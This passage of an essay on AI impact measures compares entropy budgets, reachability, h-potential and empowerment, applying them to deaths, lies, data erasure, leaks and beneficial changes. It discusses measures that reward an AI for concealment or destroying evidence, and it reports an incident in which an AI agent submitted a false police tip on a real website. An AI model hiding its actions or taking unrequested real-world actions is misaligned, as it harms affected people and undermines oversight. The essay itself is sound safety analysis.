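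Krakovna's own answer uses two kinds of weight. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, its designers can give the whole impact penalty a low weight compared with the task, and the robot will kick the bucket. But a low weight also reduces the penalty for destroying anything else on the route, so designers can also weight particular states or goals, making one bucket count for more than another. Krakovna pointed out that people may not have to supply these weights, because an agent can infer preferences from the state the world is already in.

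### Preferences in the state of the world

Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues published a method for this in 2019. It assumes that people were acting in the environment for some time before the robot arrived. The robot considers different preferences θ that they might have had and asks how likely each would have been to produce the present state s₀:

P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(θ) Σ P(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every history τ that ends in s₀. Suppose someone has crossed a room ten times, and the shortest path goes through a vase. A person who didn't care about the vase would break it with probability 1/2 on each crossing, and a careful person with probability 1/100. The vase survives all ten crossings with probability 0.001 if the person is careless and 0.90 if they are careful. An intact vase is therefore evidence that the person cares, by a likelihood ratio of more than 900 to 1.

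This saves people from having to list what they value, but the information still comes from their preferences. It also exists only where people could have done damage and refrained. A vase in a corner that nobody passes would survive whether or not anyone cared about it, and so would anything that takes no effort to preserve, such as breathable air. The evidence can also take time to build up. A bucket of bath water that has stood under a lid for five years plainly matters to someone, but after a day it looks like water that nobody has got round to emptying, so the robot would be most likely to kick over the widow's bucket in the first week.

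Cohen proposed a variant in which the agent infers the high-level features of the world that people seem to be optimising, then penalises irreversible changes to those features.

Armstrong and Krakovna ended up agreeing. Krakovna doesn't think an impact measure has to be value-free, as long as it needs less information about human preferences than teaching an AI human values in general would. Armstrong thinks limits on impact require some human preferences but not all, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. For example, neighbours who disagree about whether to drain the pool can agree that draining it would be a big change.

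### Variables that stay predictive

Donald Hobson was the only participant who tried to do without human judgement altogether. He observed that some descriptions of a physical system stay useful for longer than others. In an idealised solar system, the total energy never changes, so it stays equally informative. The positions and velocities of the few massive bodies remain useful for a long time, but those of random dust specks soon predict very little. A hash, a short code computed by scrambling the exact positions of all the objects, becomes useless almost at once.

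Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics, implies that the set of states that fit a description keeps the same volume as it evolves. The set can still stretch and fold until it extends into nearly every region of possible states. A good description picks out a set that stays compact.

Hobson's robot has one hour to act and a second hour to reverse what it did. An action counts as reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring all the good descriptive variables close to the values they would have had if it had done nothing. These variables include whether a nuclear reactor is working, but not the eddies in the pool. If the bucket's water is meant for a reactor that will explode if the salts are slightly wrong, the robot has to leave the water alone, even though it looks like any other water.

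Armstrong objected that people's idea of "similar enough" doesn't match an entropic one. Someone who needs just any liquid would accept purple alcohol, while the widow would accept no substitute. Hobson answered that his rule refers to future consequences, not human judgement. He also offered a simpler version, in which the robot must not knowably affect large amounts of energy. It may reshuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards, even if the order later turns out to matter enormously. Like Armstrong's restriction to foreseeable differences, this version ignores accidental effects on the weather, but it forbids the robot to cause a hurricane on purpose.

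Like any energy cap, the energy version would permit a fraud but forbid opening a hydroelectric dam's sluices at the operator's request. The version based on prediction is better, because it protects the reactor for the right reason. But a variable can be predictive without being important. Hobson notes that a rock's crystal structure today predicts its structure next year, so crushing a worthless pebble would count as a change.

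The widow's bucket raises a worse problem. The water's origin predicts how she will behave if she learns that someone has replaced her husband's water. But if the robot refills the bucket unobserved, the origin no longer predicts anything, so the measure registers no loss. Hobson said he would be equally unsurprised if some technique of this kind worked or if none did.

### The Gibbs paradox

Physicists faced the same question in the nineteenth century. Myrvold (2011), in *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics*, quotes an 1870 letter in which James Clerk Maxwell considers the second law exactly as true as an everyday observation about emptying a glass into the ocean: "you cannot get the same tumblerful of water out again".

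What counts as "the same" is central to the Gibbs paradox, named after Josiah Willard Gibbs. Two gases at equal temperature and pressure fill the two halves of a box, and someone removes the partition. If the gases are of different kinds, the entropy rises by

ΔS = nR ln 2

where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. If they are the same gas, they still mix, but the entropy doesn't change. The increase doesn't depend on how much the gases differ. One can imagine pairs of gases that are more and more alike, and ΔS stays at nR ln 2 until they become identical, when it drops to zero.

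The physicist Jaynes (1992) argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* that Gibbs had already resolved the paradox in the 1870s, though textbooks usually credit quantum theory. On this account, restoring a gas to its original state means recovering the macroscopic properties that someone was observing, not returning each molecule to its old position. Putting the partition back does this when the gases are identical, but when they are different, someone has to sort the molecules. The sudden drop is therefore in "what you and I mean by the words 'restore' and 'reversible'".

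Jaynes illustrates this with a story in which argon comes in two kinds that nobody today can tell apart. A later century discovers an element, "Whifnium", that lets only one kind through. Physicists today calculate no entropy change when two samples of argon mix, and all their predictions are correct. Their successors calculate an increase of nR ln 2 when the two kinds mix, even if every atom follows the same path. The difference has practical consequences, because a piston made of Whifnium can extract work from the mixing. For one mole at 300 K, half of each kind, ΔS is 5.8 joules per kelvin (J/K) and the available work is 1.7 kilojoules. One such piston yields half of this work, and a second piston that passes only the other kind yields the rest.

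Someone who didn't know about the two kinds would see heat turn completely into work, in apparent violation of the second law. A person who knew that one of the kinds was itself a mixture could produce the same apparent violation for the owner of the pistons. Jaynes therefore restates the law as the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating the variables they have chosen to define the macrostate.

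The choice of variables can differ even between two experiments on the same object. *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (Jaynes, 1965) gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt, whose entropy is a function of temperature and pressure in some experiments and of temperature, strain and electric polarisation in others. Asking for "the" entropy of the crystal is meaningless until someone specifies the variables.

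The same reasoning applies to the bucket. Suppose it holds ten litres, the pool holds fifty cubic metres, and we ignore the splash. If only the volume of water counts, mixing produces no entropy. If salt counts too, and the bucket is a tenth saltier than a pool with five grams of salt per litre, mixing produces roughly 0.07 J/K. If the bucket's molecules all contained a heavier isotope of oxygen, so that a device could sort them from the pool's, mixing would produce about 44,000 J/K, nearly four times the entropy from a kilowatt-hour of heat at room temperature. But the husband's bath water contains no such marker, so no device can sort its molecules from the pool's. That makes it the only one of the three cases that nobody can ever reverse, and it is also why mixing the molecules adds no entropy.

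### Relative to tools or to minds

Myrvold describes entropy as "means-relative". In his version of the argon story, Alice has membranes that separate two gases and Bob thinks the gases are identical, so they assign different entropies to the same mixing. Myrvold considers it misleading to call this subjective, because the membranes are physical objects that Alice has and Bob lacks. If people could keep refining their tools without limit, the entropy difference between two states would have no absolute value. He defends the approach further in *The Science of ΘΔcs* (Myrvold, 2020), where heat, work and entropy are all relative to the manipulations under consideration.

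Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, agree that thermodynamics is relative to resources but deny that it is about human beings. Maxwell thought that the second law might fail once people could handle single molecules. People can now do this, and the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed.

The Gibbs paradox therefore gives Armstrong less support than it first appears to. It shows that entropy requires a choice of variables, but the tools someone has can determine that choice, and which tools they have is a physical fact. Anyone basing an impact limit on this would have to specify whose tools count. If the AI's tools count, the entropy of a given spill changes whenever the AI gets a better instrument. The differences that tools can detect are also often not the ones people care about. The widow cares about molecules that no tool can sort, and a chemist can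 measure differences in salt that matter to nobody.

### Coarse-grainings fixed by the dynamics

Some physicists think the laws of motion leave much less choice about which differences count. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that if entropy only measured ignorance, an ice cube would melt when somebody became ignorant enough about it.

An observer starts with the variables they can measure and are interested in. If the past values of those variables help predict their future even when the present values are known, the description is incomplete and the observer refines it. The observer also merges any states that lead to the same predictions. The process ends with the coarsest description that predicts the chosen variables as well as possible, and each starting set leads to only one such description. Some variables drop out. For example, the pressure and energy of a litre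 of gas, measured once a year, are useless for predicting the next year's values because the motion of the molecules has erased any trace of them by then.

This is close to Hobson's idea, with a proof that the answer is unique. But it is unique only for a given set of starting variables, and Shalizi and Moore say explicitly that the observer chooses these. An observer who starts with the output of the industrial process will need to add the salt, while one who starts with the volume of water in the bucket never will.

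In *Quasiclassical Coarse Graining and Thermodynamic Entropy*, Gell-Mann and Hartle divide space into small volumes and follow the average energy, momentum and other conserved or nearly conserved quantities in each. These averages obey approximately deterministic equations, which is why descriptions in terms of tables and clouds are useful. But in their account, quantum mechanics alone doesn't favour this family of descriptions over others. They single it out because it underlies everyday experience.

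Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, justifies a coarse-graining by its autonomy, meaning that the variables it keeps follow their own equation, without reference to the details it discards. An arbitrary choice of variables may not have this property, so whether a choice succeeds is a fact about the system. Robertson rejects the common view that physicists coarse-grain because their measurements are imprecise.

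These arguments would help a designer of impact limits exclude many irrelevant variables, such as the positions of individual air molecules, but they would still leave more than one candidate. Shalizi and Moore accept both a thermodynamic description of a fluid, which uses a few totals for the whole system, and a hydrodynamic one, which uses local densities, because the two are suited to different questions. The volume and salt content of the water in a bucket are both legitimate physical variables, and a designer can't tell from the dynamics which of them the robot should protect.

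### Keeping options open

Economists and lawyers have also tried to give irreversibility a special status. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to act irreversibly than a comparison of average benefits would suggest. Henry counted a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduced the variety of later choices for a long time. This definition resembles the idea behind relative reachability.

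Suppose a dam is worth 100 and the valley it would flood is worth either 20 or 160, with equal probability. The valley is worth 90 on average, so building the dam looks better. But if people will know the valley's worth in a year, they can wait, then build only if it turns out to be 20. That plan is worth 130 on average, 30 more than building now. The extra 30 is the value of keeping the option open, and waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than that.

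This is a good argument for caution even when nobody yet knows what matters, as is the case when someone designs an impact limit. But the option value depends on the figures 20, 100 and 160, which are all judgements of worth. It would be zero if the valley could be worth at most 90.

*Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value*, an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, defines the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as 1 divided by the direct cost of returning to A. For the bucket, that cost might be a few seconds' work, a day in a laboratory or infinity, depending on how finely one describes A.

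The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, examining irreversible harm as a basis for environmental precaution, observed that any act is irreversible if described precisely enough, so literal irreversibility is too common to guide policy. Environmentalists who invoke irreversibility usually mean something narrower, such as a large, nearly permanent change or the loss of something money cannot replace. Precautions can be irreversible as well, since a company that buys equipment to cut its emissions can't get all its money back if the threat turns out to be small. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* similarly treats reversibility as a matter of degree, because nobody who passes up an action can later take exactly the same one. The degree depends on how much of an effect would remain if people came to regret it and changed course.

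### Protecting what nobody listed

Armstrong and Krakovna's compromise leaves open how much information about preferences a limit needs. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, suggests that it might need very little, because a simple quantity, roughly "impact on everything", might serve as an upper bound on the complicated quantity "impact on everything people care about". He finds it easy to imagine that people would also consider a measure safe if aliens with quite different minds had designed it.

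The quantity can't be the number of particles affected, since even a one-gram mass on Earth pulls on the Moon. It has to include every change that matters without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. An alien measure might well protect the reactor, but it could protect the widow's bath water only by forbidding the AI from kicking almost any bucket.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that their long list of variables would also protect things nobody put on it. The practical question is whether a far shorter list, made up of variables most people would accept, would do the same. Suppose each variable has an independent 1% chance of detecting any given harmful plan. A list of 300 variables would then catch 95% of such plans. An AI that could choose among 1,000 ways to do the same harm would still find about 49 that none of the variables detected. Reducing the undetected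 plans to one in a thousand would take 687 variables, and reducing them to one in a million would take about 1,375, so the list need not grow very fast as the AI finds more ways to do the harm.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the variables are independent. A list of prices, temperatures and pressures could miss every keepsake, however long it was. The same arithmetic also applies to harmless plans. If each variable had a 1% chance of registering a harmless plan, a list of 687 variables would block 99.9% of such plans.

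Researchers could test this. One group would write the list. Another group, who had not seen it, would describe losses they would mind and tasks they wanted done. An AI would then search for plans that caused those losses without disturbing the listed variables, and the researchers would count how many of the tasks the list blocked. After each round, the first group could add variables to cover the losses the list had missed. If new losses became rare after a few rounds and most tasks were still possible, a small set of agreed variables would be enough. If every round produced as many new losses as the one before, Armstrong's "some but not all" human preferences would have to mean a large share of them. The SafeLife experiments are encouraging because a single random goal protected patterns that nobody had named, but every kind of damage in that world changes the same few types of cell.

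## Deaths, lost trust and destroyed information under each measure

People call a death, the loss of a friend's trust and the burning of an archive irreversible, though the three have little in common physically. A good impact measure would register all three but not the many lasting changes that people want.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

*How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010), by the neurologist James Bernat, distinguishes permanent loss of a bodily function, which means the function will not return, from irreversible loss, which means it cannot return. Most laws on death require irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, but doctors test only for permanence, meaning that the heart will not restart by itself and nobody is going to restart it. Bernat considers this sufficient because irreversible loss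 then follows quickly and inevitably.

Bernat also co-wrote *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 42 experts from 18 countries, most of them experienced in organ donation. At least 75% agreed that death is the permanent absence of brain function. They also agreed that five minutes without circulation is long enough to rule out a spontaneous recovery in adults after doctors withdraw life support. In a large study of such patients, the latest spontaneous restart came after 4 minutes and 20 seconds. Procaccio and colleagues see the agreement on permanence as a reason to revise laws that still refer to irreversibility.

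The impact measures differ in the same way. The h-potential and precedence are learned estimates of whether a change will be reversed, while reachability measures whether the agent can reverse it. If nobody on a ward resuscitates patients after five minutes, recordings from the ward will contain no recoveries after that point, and h will rise there. For a robot with a defibrillator, the same patient's recovery might still be reachable.

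Permanence is a poor measure for a robot deciding whether to intervene, since a loss may be permanent only because the robot will do nothing. Doctors can use it because, in their case, somebody has already decided not to intervene.

The stepwise baseline has a similar weakness because it can miss delayed effects. A robot that unplugs a ventilator receives only a small penalty, because for a few minutes it could still plug the machine back in. Without an inaction rollout, it receives no further penalty if it then does nothing while the patient dies.

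Transplant medicine also shows that the choice of variable can determine whether a death counts as reversed. In some hospitals, surgeons pump blood through part of a dead donor's body to preserve the organs, while blocking its flow to the brain. A model that tracks only whether blood is circulating would classify the donor as alive again. The brain-based definition avoids this result.

### Death as lost information

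In 1992, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and advocate of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), proposed a much stricter test. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, he counts people as dead only when nobody could recover, even in principle, the brain structures that encode their memory and personality. He compares the brain to a computer that stops working after falling from a seventh-floor window, but whose disk still holds its contents. Merkle argues that someone whose heart has stopped is likewise not dead for at least several hours, because one can still identify the neurons and synapses. Cremation meets his criterion, and he notes that burning and stirring the ashes is also a common way to destroy classified documents.

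Bernat's and Merkle's definitions differ mainly in whose abilities count. Bernat's permanence depends on what the people present will do, his irreversibility on what medicine could do, and Merkle's criterion on what any future technology could do. A designer who uses reachability also chooses whose abilities count, by specifying the agent's actions. Merkle's criterion also needs some limit on what counts as recovery. The laws of motion preserve every detail of a burnt brain in the smoke, heat and light, so on the most literal reading of "in principle" nobody would ever count as dead.

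The undetectability measure rewards destroying evidence. It would count a killing as a smaller impact after the body was cremated, even though that is when Merkle would consider the loss final.

### Names and head counts

Suppose a town has 10,000 inhabitants, with 100 births and 100 deaths in a typical year. If the state records only how many people are alive, killing one of them changes it from 10,000 to 9,999. The next birth, on average less than four days later, changes it back. Because a population of 10,000 remains easy to reach, the relative reachability penalty is close to zero, and h is flat because the number falls as often as it rises. A designer can make these measures register the death only by including who is alive in the state.

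Once the state includes names, the first death makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The mathematics is the same as for the vases, so the tenth death adds only about 0.001. The h-potential does better because it in effect counted the broken vases in the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, and if deaths work the same way, the tenth adds as much as the first.

The h-potential treats births and deaths alike. Each named person passes from not yet born to living to dead. Both steps are one-way, so with λ = 0.5 each raises h by 1. A robot would therefore receive the same penalty for safely delivering a baby as for killing someone.

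Relative reachability can also depend on how long the victim would have lived. In the version with inaction rollouts, Krakovna and colleagues give the situation k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. Suppose the steps are months and the victim would have lived for another L months. Killing them makes half of the states unreachable during those months and makes no difference afterwards, so the penalty is

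½ (1 − γ^L)

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.50 for someone with forty years left to live and 0.06 for someone with one year left. Some people would accept a measure that takes remaining years into account, but here the weighting is a by-product of the discount rate.

An entropy budget wrongly counts a death as a reduction in impact. Fossil fuel use averages roughly two kilowatts per person worldwide. Over forty years, that is about 700,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), all of which ends up as heat. If the penalty counts only entropy above the do-nothing course, killing someone with forty years to live creates an offset worth about 700,000 allowances of 1 kWh. Fowler's two-sided cap would register the fall, but would treat it the same as someone permanently switching off a two-kilowatt heater.

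Of these measures, empowerment responds most directly to a death, because a dead person's actions have no effect on anything. But combining the power of several people into one total is difficult. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for total power, P, every person adds a positive term to a sum that should be small. With two people at one bit each and ξ = 1, the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them dies and the sum includes only the living, it falls to 1/2 and P rises to 1. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the dead in the sum. But someone who can attain no goals has a power of log₂ 0, which is minus infinity, so a single death would outweigh everything else.

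### What a lie does to trust

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) separated the effect of lying from the effect of bad treatment. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game with an unseen partner. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it, pass it on, or take $3 and leave the rest, though few chose the last option. If they passed on the $6, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

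The partner's decisions actually followed a script. Every participant saw the partner return nothing in rounds 1 and 2, and $9 in each later round. If participants kept the money in a round, they still saw what the partner would have returned. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants received handwritten notes in which the partner promised to return $12. Before round 3, some participants received a promise that the partner would always return $9, some an apology, some both and some neither.

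The table shows, in percentage points, how each message changed the share of participants who passed the money, compared with a group that received no messages. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated the figures by fitting a recovery curve, and the last column extrapolates that curve.

| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies before rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
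| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Participants who had received no lies regained their trust as they watched the partner behave well. A promise sped up this recovery but did not change how much trust they eventually regained, and the apology had no significant effect on recovery. Participants who had received lies recovered much less, although the partner had otherwise treated them the same way. Among them, a promise raised the share who passed in round 3 by only about 7 percentage points.

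Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception. That is a strong claim to base on four rounds, with a standard error of 17 points in the long-run estimate, but the gap in round 6 is clear. The experiment may understate the damage, because people often avoid someone who has cheated them and so never see the later good behaviour. It also involved strangers, and a lie might do more harm in an established relationship. The lies cost both sides money. In the long run, the participant and partner would together earn an estimated $12.28 per round after lies, compared with $16.72 without any messages, out of a possible $18.

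Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that public conflicts over risk come from distrust rather than ignorance or irrationality. In his work on nuclear energy, he found that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it, which he called the asymmetry principle. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) suggest a limit to the principle, since people's existing trust in an industry also affected how they responded to news about it.

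Trust that is lost faster than it is gained can still be recovered. Suppose trust has levels from 0 to 3, one bad event takes it from 3 to 0, and each good event raises it by one level. Trust then cycles from 0 through 1 and 2 to 3 and back to 0. The h-potential is flat, as it is for the robot that circulates among three rooms, and every level can be reached again. Discounted reachability does reflect the slow recovery, because level 0 has a reachability of γ from level 3, while level 3 has a reachability of only γ³ from level 0. Slovic's principle is about how fast trust is lost and gained, whereas the experiment with lies is evidence of a loss that may last.

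### Where the loss of trust shows up

By round 6, participants in both groups had the same options and had seen the same returns, but the share who passed differed by 36 percentage points. The groups differed in what they remembered and what they expected the partner to do next. A model that recorded only the money would put them in the same state, so any measure based on it would miss the effect of the lies.

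Suppose a household robot reads someone's diary and returns it to the exact spot where it lay. If the owner finds out, she may never trust the robot again, or she may stop keeping a diary. Her memory of finding out is a physical change in her brain, but an entropy budget gives it no more weight than any other change of the same size.

If she never finds out, she loses no trust, and the robot leaves hardly any evidence. The undetectability measure therefore gives the robot more reason to hide what it did than to leave the diary alone.

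The h-potential and relative reachability can measure the owner's loss of trust only if the state includes her beliefs. Relative reachability then also depends on how persuasive the robot is. If the robot could win back her trust with a better lie, the loss would count as reversible, just as a robot that could mend vases would incur no penalty for breaking them. Most people would consider the second lie a further harm.

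Empowerment assigns the loss of trust to the wrong person, the liar instead of the victim. In the trust game, a participant can take $3, take $6 or pass $6, so the participant has 1.58 bits of empowerment with or without trust. The partner who lies can choose among five amounts to return, or 2.32 bits, but only if the participant passes. A long-run fall of 37 percentage points in the share who pass therefore reduces the partner's empowerment by an average of 0.86 bits per round. An agent under attainable utility preservation would have some reason to avoid such a loss, but it would be a reason to avoid being caught.

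### The cost of erasing a terabyte

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. For N bits at temperature T, it is

Q ≥ N kT ln 2

*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains that the laws governing particles never merge two detailed states into one. Erasing a bit sets a memory to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so the difference between the two cases has to continue somewhere else, usually as heat in the surroundings. In this sense, nobody has ever destroyed any information, and the contents of a burnt archive persist in the motions of molecules that nobody can track.

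Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's bound with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead to the right-hand side wherever it had started, and raised the barrier again. Single runs sometimes released less heat than the bound, but the average didn't. As they slowed the cycle, the average fell towards the bound of kT ln 2, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

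A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so erasing it takes at least about 2 × 10^−8 joules. Heating a litre of water by 80 K to make tea takes about 335 kilojoules, more than 10^13 times as much. At that minimum energy per bit, 335 kilojoules would be enough to erase every digital record in the world.

Real machines need more energy than the Landauer limit. Bérut and colleagues put the energy that silicon circuits used per operation at about a thousand times that limit, and a disk also needs energy to keep spinning while it is overwritten. However, an agent often doesn't need to overwrite the data. If the disk is encrypted and nobody has another copy of the key, erasing the 256-bit key makes the entire terabyte unreadable.

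Some philosophers of physics dispute Landauer's principle. According to *Maxwell's Demon* (2026), critics object that nobody has proved it independently of the second law, so using it to defend the second law is circular. Bennett considers this the best of the objections. The dispute matters little for impact limits, because if the principle were false, erasing an archive might release even less heat.

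The total entropy production can be zero, because erasing random bits can lower the entropy of the data by as much as it raises the entropy of the surroundings. Bennett compares this to slowly compressing a gas, which also transfers entropy without creating any. Erasing bits whose values are already known does produce entropy, because the data has no entropy to lose and so nothing offsets the increase in the surroundings.

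The minimum cost also depends on what the eraser knows. del Rio, Åberg and colleagues (2010), in *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy*, write it as

W = H(S|O) kT ln 2

where H(S|O) is how uncertain the observer O is about the system S, in bits. Someone who knows that a bit is 1 can switch it to 0 at no cost, while someone who doesn't know has to pay the full kT ln 2. del Rio and colleagues show that the cost can even be negative if the observer's memory is entangled with the system, a kind of correlation that exists only in quantum physics. An agent that has memorised a letter could thus erase it more cheaply than one that hasn't read it. The cost doesn't depend on whether anyone else has read the letter or wants to.

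### An archive that anyone could type

If a robot erases a disk that it can write to, relative reachability still counts the old contents as reachable, in a few more steps. The robot can put any sequence of bits on the disk, including the one it just erased, and the definition takes the maximum over everything the robot could do, whether or not it knows which bits to write. Empowerment has the same flaw, since a robot that can fill a disk of n bits however it likes has n bits of empowerment over it both before and after the erasure.

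One remedy is to require a return plan that works given what the agent knows, as Moldovan and Abbeel did for their Mars rover. Another is to record the archive only as "intact" or "lost", with no transition from "lost" to "intact". The penalty is then 0.5, but only because the designer has already identified the archive as important.

The h-potential depends on the recordings. If random behaviour flips one bit at a time, every flip is as likely as its reverse, so h is the same for the archive as for random noise unless the recordings tend to begin with the archive on the disk.

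### The last copy and the first leak

People usually mind losing the last copy of something far more than losing a spare. Thermodynamics does distinguish the two cases. Bennett shows that if x and y are known to be identical, one can erase y with the operation

y := y − x

and restore it with y := y + x. Each operation exactly undoes the other, so in principle neither has to produce any entropy. Erasing the last copy has no such inverse. Physics thus draws the line in the right place, but for a terabyte the difference in minimum cost is only 2 × 10^−8 joules, which no practical budget would notice.

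Relative reachability assigns no penalty to the loss of a spare copy, because the agent can make another from the one that remains. This is nearly right, but spares also protect against accidents. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year. The chance of losing all the copies that year is one in a million with three copies and one in a hundred with one. An agent that deletes two of the three therefore makes total loss ten thousand times as likely without making anything unreachable. The fifty-year undetectability test overstates the loss of a spare. If the copies are on paper and would all have lasted, a missing spare leaves about as much evidence as a missing original.

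Disclosing a secret copies information without destroying any. In Bennett's notation it is y := y + x with y initially blank, so it too can in principle produce no entropy. The reverse operation, y := y − x, is equally simple in theory, but in practice it would mean finding everyone who had learned the secret and removing it from their memories and devices.

A leak matters more when the secret can't be changed, like a patient's diagnosis, than when its owner can quickly replace it, like a password. Relative reachability and the h-potential will register either leak if the state records who knows what. The undetectability test will probably register a leak strongly, since each new copy is further evidence. Empowerment doesn't register a password leak, because anyone could already have typed the right password by luck. A measure of the goals people could attain if they tried would count the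 leak as a gain for everyone who learned the password, and as a loss for the owner only to the extent that the model predicts how others will use it.

### Good changes that do not reverse

Boiling an egg is irreversible in almost every sense. It uses energy, nobody has a practical way to make the egg raw again, and in any recording the raw egg comes before the boiled one. Relative reachability penalises the cook if the model records this particular egg, but if it records only whether the kitchen has raw eggs, a trip to the shop restores the state. As with the omelette, the reward for the meal can outweigh the penalty if the irreversible change is part of the task.

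Learning is harder to excuse in this way, because it often happens as a side effect. Suppose a child picks up ten skills by watching a robot at work, and the robot can teach skills but cannot remove them. Relative reachability gives this the same penalty as breaking ten vases, because the two cases are mathematically identical. The child's new abilities don't offset the penalty if the measure counts only losses of reachability. The child's empowerment may rise, depending on what counts as an action. Learning to write adds new actions if they are defined as things the child can do on purpose, but not if they are defined as muscle movements, because the child could always have made the movements that write a sentence.

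People sometimes want a change because it is irreversible. The campaign to eradicate smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980, aimed to make future outbreaks impossible. An entropy budget would count the entropy from making and refrigerating the vaccines, and from all the fuel that the survivors went on to use. Under the undetectability test, the survival of millions of people who would otherwise have died would count as a detectable effect.

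Relative reachability would give an agent that eradicated a disease an odd incentive to keep some of the pathogen. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep samples of the smallpox virus. As long as the agent could obtain a sample, outbreaks would remain reachable, so eradication would incur only a small penalty. The main penalty would come from destroying the last sample.

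### The cases compared

In the table, D marks an entry that follows from the measure's definition, and S marks one that depends on how the designer describes states or actions. The entropy column gives the change compared with doing nothing, and the evidence column refers to the fifty-year test. The empowerment column covers the empowerment of the people affected, not the agent's. It contains no false alarms, but it misses the cases that depend on what people know or believe.

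| Case | Do people mind? | Entropy | h-potential | Evidence | Relative reachability | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one person | yes | falls (D) | rises with names, flat with a head count (S) | small if traces fade (D) | 0.5 with names, near 0 with a head count (S) | victim's falls to zero (D) |
| A lie the victim discovers | yes | near 0 (D) | rises if beliefs count and trust does not recover (S) | usually small (D) | a loss if beliefs count (S) | victim's unchanged (D) |
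| Erasing the last copy | yes | near 0 (D) | depends on the recordings (S) | large if it would have lasted (D) | near 0 for a disk, 0.5 for "archive lost" (S) | unchanged (D) |
| Erasing a spare copy | slightly | near 0 (D) | depends on the recordings (S) | like the last copy (D) | near 0 (D) | unchanged (D) |
| Disclosing a secret | usually | near 0 (D) | rises if the state records who knows (S) | large if copies spread (D) | a loss if the state records who knows (S) | unchanged (D) |
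| Boiling an egg | no | rises (D) | rises if the state records the egg (S) | small (D) | a loss for this egg, near 0 for any egg (S) | hardly changes (S) |
| A child learning to write | no | near 0 (D) | rises if the state records skills (S) | large if the writing lasts (D) | a loss if the state records skills (S) | rises if skills count as actions (S) |
| Eradicating smallpox | no | rises (D) | rises if the state records the disease (S) | very large (D) | small until the last sample is gone (S) | survivors' rises (D) |

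## How reversibility is judged for software agents in use

Developers of AI agents that edit files, send email and fill in web forms need a way to judge reversibility even though the dispute about physics is unresolved. Before each action, a person or a program has to judge whether anyone could undo it if it turned out to be a mistake. Several proposals from 2026 describe ways to make that judgement and show what developers base it on.

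### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's tip form as though it might have information about a case listed there. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

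Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the cases found so far as having had "minimal real-world impact". The physical impact was close to zero. Running the model and sending the form probably took less energy than boiling a cup of water, so a 1 kWh allowance would have covered at least forty such submissions.

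*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police still objected, complaining that nobody had informed them for months. In the statement that Fortune quotes, they also pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families, and called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

By October, Anthropic could only tell the police that the tip was false. That was enough because nobody had acted on the tip. If a detective had spent August following it up, the correction would have come too late to prevent the wasted work.

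### Undoing and compensating

Database engineers have long distinguished between undoing a step and making up for it. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long transactions into "sagas", in which each step has a matching step that compensates for it if a later one fails. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. They sort actions into four classes:

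- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when the agent deletes a file it has just created.
- Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further step leads to an acceptable result. The agent can send a correction after an email, or pay a fee to cancel a ticket.
- Irreversible actions have no affordable compensation. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

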